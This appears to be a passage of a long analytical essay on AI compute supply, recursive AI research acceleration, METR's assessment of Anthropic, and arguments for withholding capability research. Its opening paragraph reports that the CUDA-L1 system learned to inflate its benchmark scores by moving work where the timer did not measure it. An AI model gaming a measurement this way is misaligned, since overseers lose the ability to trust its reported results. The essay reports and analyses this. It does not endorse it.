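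Some later results look much bigger. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster GPU code, and reported an average speed-up of 3.12 times on 250 test problems. A few very large gains pulled up that average, and the median was only 1.42 times. The comparison was with standard library code, which is easier to beat than kernels that a large company's engineers have already tuned. During development, the system had also learned to inflate its scores by moving work to a part of the GPU that the timer didn't measure. AlphaEvolve's figures are more convincing because Google measured them on its own working systems, though outsiders can't check them.

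Work of this kind is also limited, because even perfect kernels can't make a chip run faster than its peak speed. AI systems that help design better chips can improve performance further, but those chips have to be manufactured first.

### What limits the supply

An AI chip needs processors, memory and packaging, and production grows only as fast as the scarcest of them. In 2025 the scarce parts were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. Nvidia has since raised its supplier commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through multiyear memory contracts.

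Shortages make spending figures misleading. Meta cited higher component prices when it raised its spending forecast earlier in 2026, so some of the extra money will not buy more equipment. Microsoft has cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering planned capacity.

Chip factories take longest to expand. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which is still slow enough to delay models. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer in 2025 that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and customers.

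Electricity use rises roughly in line with spending. Chips' performance per watt is improving at about the same rate as their performance per dollar, so a million dollars' worth of chips draws about as much power as it did several years ago. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the largest system in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. The largest AI data centres in late 2026 are approaching 1 gigawatt.

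Buyers also pay far more than chips cost to make. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in its latest quarter, so its prices averaged about four times its direct costs. Google gets chips of its own design at close to production cost, and one of them, the TPU v6e, offers about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Competition could therefore make computing much cheaper without any advance in engineering, but this saving could happen only once. For now, prices may rise instead. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders and will introduce new prices in its next financial year.

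Budgets are also close to a limit. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations generated $542.9 billion. This was the first time investment exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. The companies can borrow the difference, as Amazon did when it raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter alone, but lenders will eventually want evidence that the investment is profitable.

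Epoch AI expected total AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If investment kept growing by 70 per cent a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years. An economy could invest that much in AI only if AI were already making it grow much faster.

Investors and buyers disagree about how soon the growth will slow. In a Bank of America survey in November 2026, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, as PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports. PYMNTS's own survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, between May and July, found none who planned to cut their AI budgets. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75 per cent in its next financial year.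 Its forecast deserves some weight because it has promised suppliers $203 billion for that year and will lose a lot of money if customers' orders don't come.

### If spending stops rising

If companies kept buying chips but stopped increasing their budgets, the amount of new compute sold each year would depend entirely on how fast chips improved.

| Year | Spending up 70% a year, chips up 49% | Flat spending, chips up 49% | Flat spending, chips up 30% |
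| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

With a flat budget, compute still grows exponentially, but after four years the world adds at most about an eighth as much new compute as it would have if budgets had kept growing. The total stock keeps rising as long as new purchases add more compute than companies retire. If chips also stopped improving, the stock would level off once purchases only replaced worn-out equipment.

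The 49 per cent rate is probably too optimistic for a market that has stopped growing, because it comes from three years in which sales grew very rapidly and every designer had a strong reason to hurry. Nvidia could still pay for new designs, because its operating expenses are a small share of its revenue. If revenue stayed flat and each generation cost 50 per cent more to develop than the last, operating expenses would rise from 8.5 per cent of revenue to 43 per cent after four generations. That would be more than half of the company's gross profit, but not all of it. Manufacturers might be more cautious, since they build new plants largely to fill the extra orders they expect. The slower long-run rate of about 30 per cent a year seems a safer guess, with a possible one-off fall in prices as shortages ease.

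The hardware loop has therefore compounded mainly by attracting more spending. Growth in compute has not accelerated so far. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Cheaper computing makes more uses of AI profitable, but those uses may not bring in enough money to pay for the next round of investment.

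A slowdown in spending would also make secrets about training methods more valuable. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a method that saves a tenth of the compute is equivalent to about 42 days of growth. If better chips were the only source of growth, at 49 per cent a year, a competitor that didn't know the method would need about 96 days to make up the difference.

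## Whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress

AI could still improve quickly if companies stop raising their spending on chips, as long as AI systems take over enough of the work of finding better methods. In a small example of this feedback, the AI system AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

### The growth equation

Economists use one equation to weigh the help from better systems against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research that goes into raising it. Then, for some constant c:

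growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^−β

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the pace of improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" because it falls below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 1 and the amount of research stays the same, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

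Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips might run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, which means λ/β is above 1. If λ/β is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

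With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^−0.2, or 0.87, times as long as the last. With λ = 0.7, each takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long. If the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling | Months taken, λ/β = 1.2 | Months taken, λ/β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Third | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 13.8 |
| All five | 23 | 47 |

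In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would occur within 46 months. No real technology could follow the equation that far, since a training run always needs some compute, but the early part of the curve could still be accurate. A ratio of 1.2 can also come from smaller exponents, which are more realistic if researchers duplicate work. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates more gradually.

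Suppose one of two identical laboratories finds the method that saves a tenth of the compute. Both are run entirely by AI researchers on fixed hardware, and neither learns from the other. The method immediately raises the first laboratory's efficiency by 11 per cent, which would otherwise have taken about four weeks when efficiency doubles every six months. According to the equation, that laboratory then reaches every later level of efficiency about four weeks before its rival, however fast growth becomes. Feedback doesn't lengthen the four-week lead, but it does widen the gap in efficiency. Once efficiency doubles every month, a laboratory four weeks ahead has nearly twice its rival's efficiency.

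### Is the ratio above 1?

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but past growth can be used to estimate their ratio. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, R^λ × A^−β must have stayed constant, so λ/β equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort.

Eth and Davidson used this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for Forethought. They estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between Ho and colleagues' estimate of eight months for training models and an informal estimate of under four months for running them. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, so the ratio was probably above 1. If so, AI systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better systems within months,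 without new chips.

The conclusion depends heavily on both growth rates. If efficiency doubles every six months, or fourfold a year, and research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, the ratio is ln 4 / ln 2.5, or about 1.5. If both grow threefold a year, it is 1. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1-fold for efficiency, with threefold growth in effort, gives about 0.7. Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress therefore differ enough to change whether the equation predicts an explosion or a slowdown.

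Scale-dependent methods make the estimate even less reliable. If much of the measured progress came from running the Transformer with ever larger compute budgets, researchers achieved less than the growth in efficiency suggests, and AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would not get that part of the gain.

### Whether experiments hold research back

Automated AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and nearly all the rest for experiments. A company could run a million automated researchers and find that most of them were waiting for chips.

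How much this matters depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. If σ is well above 1, many extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by thinking harder about which ones to run. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers add nothing once compute runs short. Between these extremes lies a ceiling. With σ = 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs:

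research input = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, research input is 1. Raising labour to 10 with compute still at 1 brings research input to 1.8, and no amount of labour can bring it above 2.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on the wages and research compute of leading AI developers. They got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not stop an acceleration. The second accounted for the rising expense of experiments near the scale of the largest AI models, and gave a σ of about 0.

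Developers have bought far more compute per researcher as chips have become cheaper, which can fit both models. They may have been replacing people's work with compute, or each researcher may have needed more compute to run a worthwhile experiment. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive. They suggest a more conclusive experiment, in which a company gives teams random amounts of labour and compute, though they admit it would be expensive.

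Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laboratory halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments at that quality on the same chips. They add that more efficient methods could also shorten training runs that take months.

This reply works best for methods whose value shows up in small models. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would probably be good at finding such methods but slow to find ones that help only in very large runs. They might still make a lot of progress before running out of things to learn from small experiments, but nobody knows how much.

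### How strong the feedback was in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in the number of human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained per point of capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They put the return to research, λ/β, at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Like *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Judging from scaling data, the third quantity is about 6.5, so doubling a model's effective compute raises its score by about 4.5 points.

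The middle quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At 9 per cent, the feedback would have about 60 per cent of the required strength. If λ and β are both 1 and outside inputs do not grow, the growth equation implies that each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

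They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expect the 9 per cent to rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. There was no public figure for how much any laboratory spends on AI labour compared with people and experiments, which would help in estimating the middle quantity.

Even a strong effect could be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI systems can improve only one of them. They can at most halve the total cost, and further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt. AI systems might also improve much faster at tuning algorithms, where a computer can check the result, than at work that is harder to judge.

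### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge the strength of this feedback from published models and companies' own statements. On 5 November, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study based on data from inside Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

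METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcounts, internal surveys, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic gained about as much on benchmarks in the year after that date as in the two years before it. The recent scores include those of three unreleased models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October 2026.

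Overall, METR judges, partly from evidence that readers can't see, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team disagreed, but most accepted the estimate of about 2.

The benchmark figure depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. For example, if its true earlier pace was about 36 per cent faster than measured, the figure would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to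 benchmarks less than other companies do.

### What the acceleration implies about methods

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing at its old rate, and it presumably still accounted for a good deal of Anthropic's progress. But steady growth can't explain why the scores began to rise faster.

If growth in compute didn't speed up, something else must have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9. Suppose training compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold, and that benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 172-fold a year (15^1.9). With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 34-fold a year instead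 of threefold. Under the lower estimate of 1.4, it would have to grow about ninefold.

A ninefold rate is within the range of existing estimates that include post-training. Growth of 34-fold would be extraordinary, which is a reason to suspect that the true acceleration is below 1.9 or that Anthropic improved faster on the tasks in the index than on others. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and compute is important, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

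AI labour was one input that did grow. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate of 80 per cent is much weaker than the measurement of the trend. Anthropic can plot its models' scores, but it can't compare itself with a version of the company that didn't use AI. Much of the public evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto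 freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

If AI makes half of a researcher's job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54 per cent as long, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. The company may gain less than that if researchers have to wait for chips to test their extra ideas.

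People also seem to overestimate the help they get. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Redwood Research guessed that the real gain at Anthropic was equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast, well short of the fourfold gain staff had reported.

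Records of work are harder to exaggerate, but they can still mislead. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models this increase makes each researcher more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. AI systems can write more code than a person would for the same task, which would make each line worth less.

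Random assignment avoids both problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that METR published at the end of November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The task is narrow, but with enough participants a test like this could show how much a better model contributes to research.

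### Where METR could be wrong

METR lists reasons the acceleration might be smaller than it thinks. The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, causes other than AI may have mattered more, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also lists reasons it might be larger. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, AI is taking over more research tasks, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

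METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop further progress in the following 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, since its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The finding also doesn't settle the argument about experiments, because Anthropic's stock of chips has been growing very fast and METR could not observe what automated researchers would achieve if the stock stopped growing.

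Most of the gain so far has come from AI assisting people. KSL quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

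### Which earlier findings still hold

Anthropic had been raising its own estimates for months. Its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, track the AECI trend. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months ahead at the old pace of 13.6 points a year, but the card for the later Claude Opus 4.7 put that model only 1 point above the line. Subsequent cards made it less plausible that Mythos was a single jump, which had been a reasonable reading until then. Zvi reports that Anthropic estimated the acceleration as at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's estimate of 1.9 supersedes both, and is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models.

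Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version allowed that the company might already exceed that factor. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's indicators, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic uses as a warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

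An earlier acceleration had a different cause, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models left out of the fit. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit on these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

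That change began in 2024, when developers scaled up reinforcement learning and let models use more compute per answer. It is therefore evidence that a new method can accelerate progress without AI doing much of the research. METR's comparison starts a new period in October 2025, when reasoning models were already well established, so the acceleration METR found is in addition to the earlier one.

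Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The November report gives no reason to set this result aside. Both studies find acceleration mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and neither shows that it extends to other work.

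The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He read the results of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks as flat. METR studied a different company and different tasks, so it hasn't refuted his reading, which fits the possibility that benchmark scores are rising faster than research ability. But the lack of a clear acceleration among released models is no longer good evidence that nothing has changed inside the laboratories. Zvi, who disagrees with the sceptics, grants that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. That reading is hard to maintain for Anthropic once the unreleased models are included.

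METR's estimate of the speedup is also higher than some forecasts. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The low end of METR's range barely overlaps with Greenblatt's forecast, and its central estimate is well above it.

The conclusion Cunningham and colleagues reached in September still holds, because they asked a different question. Progress at Anthropic can be twice as fast as before while the company adds chips, people and AI agents, and still slow down if it stops adding them. METR's findings make it more likely that the 9 per cent figure is out of date, but the published part of the report lacks the numbers needed to replace it.

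## The argument for secrecy, premise by premise

If better models are already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, publishing a better training method may also speed up the research that comes after it. The case for keeping such methods secret rests on five premises:

1. Other developers use published capability research.
2. The effect of a published advance grows because advances compound.
3. Safety research needs time, and faster progress takes some of that time away.
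4. Withholding an advance gains time.
5. The time gained is worth more than secrecy costs.

The first four premises are empirical claims, although the third is a forecast about research nobody has done yet. The fifth is partly a value judgement. Researchers can try to estimate how much a delay would lower the risk of a catastrophe, but they cannot measure how many months of waiting for new medicines that reduction is worth.

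Developers might use a published method that they would otherwise have found themselves a month later, in which case secrecy would have gained only that month. The argument for secrecy can work without compounding if a single advance matters enough on its own, but compounding makes publishing even a small advance seem dangerous.

### Who has argued for secrecy

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early version of the argument in an email to Elon Musk and other colleagues on 2 January 2016, according to UPI (2024). He was discussing an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system very quickly goes from modest abilities to far beyond human ones. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sutskever concluded that OpenAI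 should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though he favoured sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, after Musk sued the company.

OpenAI made a milder version of this plan public in its 2018 Charter. The company said it then published most of its AI research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, while sharing safety research would become more important. It also worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI's more recent *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not cover publishing research, and it calls the company's old worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced".

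The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further in November 2018 by applying secrecy to its own safety research. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and Soares argued that nobody can tell in advance what such work will lead to. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in calculations and has never made a computer faster, or probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

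Soares also had a reason for secrecy unrelated to rivals. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding some lines of thought in case they led to something dangerous, and they said they could think more freely at closed retreats. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, even though it would make it substantially harder to recruit, raise money and get outside feedback. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the institute had made less progress than it expected and was scaling the research back. This is weak evidence against secrecy, because the work was speculative from the start.

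*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, relies more on compounding than any other statement of the argument. Replying to safety researchers who saw benefits in advancing capabilities, Conjecture argued that even a small gain can bring catastrophe significantly closer if it comes early in a period of exponential growth. This conflicts with Sutskever's earlier view that openness was harmless early on and would become dangerous later.

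The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made the broadest call for voluntary secrecy in May 2024. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) argued that researchers should share almost all ideas about AI only in private, with trusted colleagues. Many more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, and Leake thinks making it safe is harder. By this reasoning, even a safety result is harmful, however small its effect, if it helps the people building powerful AI more than those trying to make it safe.

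In *Why a research ban?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. They grant that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but guess that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies. A ban would also slow down people who might find a result independently, whereas a laboratory that withholds a paper can only hope that nobody else finds it.

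### What a head start is worth

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and a laboratory publishes a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3. If every developer adopts the method at once, effective compute triples. Without the method, the same increase would have taken:

log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 years, or about 5.7 months

The table covers the case where the laboratory withholds the method and someone else publishes it 12 months later. It gives the number of months until effective compute reaches the level at which models become dangerous, for three possible values of that level. It assumes that advances only multiply.

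| Dangerous level, relative to today | Method published now | Method withheld for 12 months | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 2.7 months | 8.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 20 times | 9.9 months | 12.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 100 times | 18.3 months | 18.3 months | None |

Withholding gains the full 5.7 months only if models become dangerous before the other group finds the method. In the second row, the rediscovery triples effective compute from 10 to 30 times today's level, which takes it past the dangerous level. In the last row, both cases have the same methods and compute from month 12 onwards, so the head start disappears well before models become dangerous.

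Conjecture's argument about exponential growth therefore doesn't work if hardware and algorithmic advances only multiply each other. A small early gain brings every later level of effective compute forward by the same amount of time, even though the absolute gap keeps growing. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 100,000 to bring a dangerous model forward by five years.

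Conjecture also notes that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. This doesn't help its case, because a head start on an S-curve still only moves progress forward by the length of the head start, and the difference in ability shrinks as the curve flattens.

Methods that save more at larger scale don't change the conclusion by themselves either. If other developers find such a method before budgets have grown, they will get the larger saving whether or not the first laboratory published it.

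Part of the head start lasts if there is feedback, meaning that the better models also speed up research. Suppose they make all other progress 10 per cent faster. During the 12 months in which the method would otherwise have stayed secret, developers make 13.2 months' worth of ordinary progress. If the laboratory had withheld the method, they would have made only 12 months' worth by the time they found it, leaving them 1.2 months' worth behind. They would then have the better models too, and would need about 1.1 months to catch up. With a 50 per cent speedup, they would need four months.

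These speedups are hypothetical, and a single method probably speeds up research by less than 50 per cent. METR's estimates imply that all of Anthropic's AI tools together made its progress about 1.7 times as fast. In 2017, when Google's researchers published the Transformer, no language model could do much to help AI researchers, so this kind of feedback was close to zero. Feedback can also come through funding, if a published method leads to a popular product that attracts investors.

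The argument for secrecy therefore holds only if models will become dangerous before other groups would have found the method, or if the method will speed up a lot of other work in the meantime. Both are more likely now than they were in 2016, which supports Sutskever's view that openness becomes more dangerous over time.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead that better algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous AI on consumer hardware, where governments would find it very hard to stop them. If a treaty stopped all growth in training compute while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a threefold saving would be worth a full year of progress instead of 5.7 months. After ten years, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹, which 50 ordinary laptops could perform in a year. Compute requirements could fall much more slowly than this, because some methods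 save little at small budgets. Coordinating 50 laptops is also hard. But this version of the argument relies only on multiplication, and it is stronger than Conjecture's.

### If others will do it soon anyway

Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks safety researchers usually do little to speed up AI. RLHF is the obvious test of this view, because Christiano developed it for safety and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that companies could have made similar products by other means, and that as RLHF became more useful, somebody was more certain to develop it. Christiano expects accidental gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed up AI.

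Suppose safety researchers make up a twentieth of the field and a fifth of their work advances capabilities as a side effect. They would then cause about 1 per cent of all progress, and each year of their work would bring later advances forward by less than four days. Christiano similarly guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

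Conjecture replies that researchers overestimate how obvious their ideas are to everyone else. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT, and they faced little commercial pressure, so a useful idea could go unused for a long time. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Once it did, laboratories began training models to reason this way. Conjecture claims that the delay "drastically slowed down progress", but doesn't estimate by how much.

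In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic and Christiano estimated the effect of ChatGPT. The critic thought it was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of it to RLHF. Christiano thought this was far too high until he learned that the critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent. He was happy to accept that. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring advanced AI one to two weeks closer, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it one to four weeks closer in all.

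The critic thought this money would speed up the most dangerous research three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment would, because more of it would go directly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. These numbers are guesses, but even the higher ones amount to only weeks of speed-up from one of the most successful AI products ever released.

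Conjecture also argues that small accelerations add up if every researcher excuses their own. This is correct but incomplete. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten methods that each save a tenth of the compute bring progress forward by five and a half months, provided their savings multiply. But if the savings only multiply, and other developers would have found each method a month later anyway, the whole head start is gone a month after the last method appears.

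Christiano's objection doesn't rule out all harm from publishing early. Another commenter pointed out that if someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it couldn't have done much good for safety either. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner matters a lot" and that any negative effect has to be weighed against the positive ones. By that reasoning, a researcher who claims credit for developing a safety technique two years early also has to count any harm it does in those two years.

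The objection is stronger now than in 2023 for ideas that companies are looking for. Companies spend far more on research than they did then, and AI agents do part of the work, so useful ideas are less likely to go unnoticed. However, the evidence on how fast groups rediscover withheld results is mixed. The objection is weaker for unusual ideas, such as MIRI's, that few others are pursuing.

### Storing up a jump

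Christiano also thinks holding back could make later progress more abrupt. If researchers had avoided RLHF, he argues, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have sped up suddenly when they realised their mistake. Researchers call this kind of unused potential an overhang.

He applies the same reasoning to spending, and would prefer the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A company that finds its $1 billion model unexpectedly valuable could raise the money for a run ten times as large fairly quickly. If the model had cost $10 billion, a run ten times as large would require $100 billion and far more chips than anyone could buy at short notice.

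The 12-month example contains a small jump of this kind. Effective compute triples at once when another group publishes the withheld method. With immediate publication, the same tripling happens a year earlier, when models are weaker. If the method's saving grows with scale, the later jump could be much larger than threefold. But on any given date, effective compute is never higher if the method is withheld than if it is published. Delay is therefore worse only if the harm from the sudden jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time, for example because companies and regulators have had no practice with slightly weaker systems.

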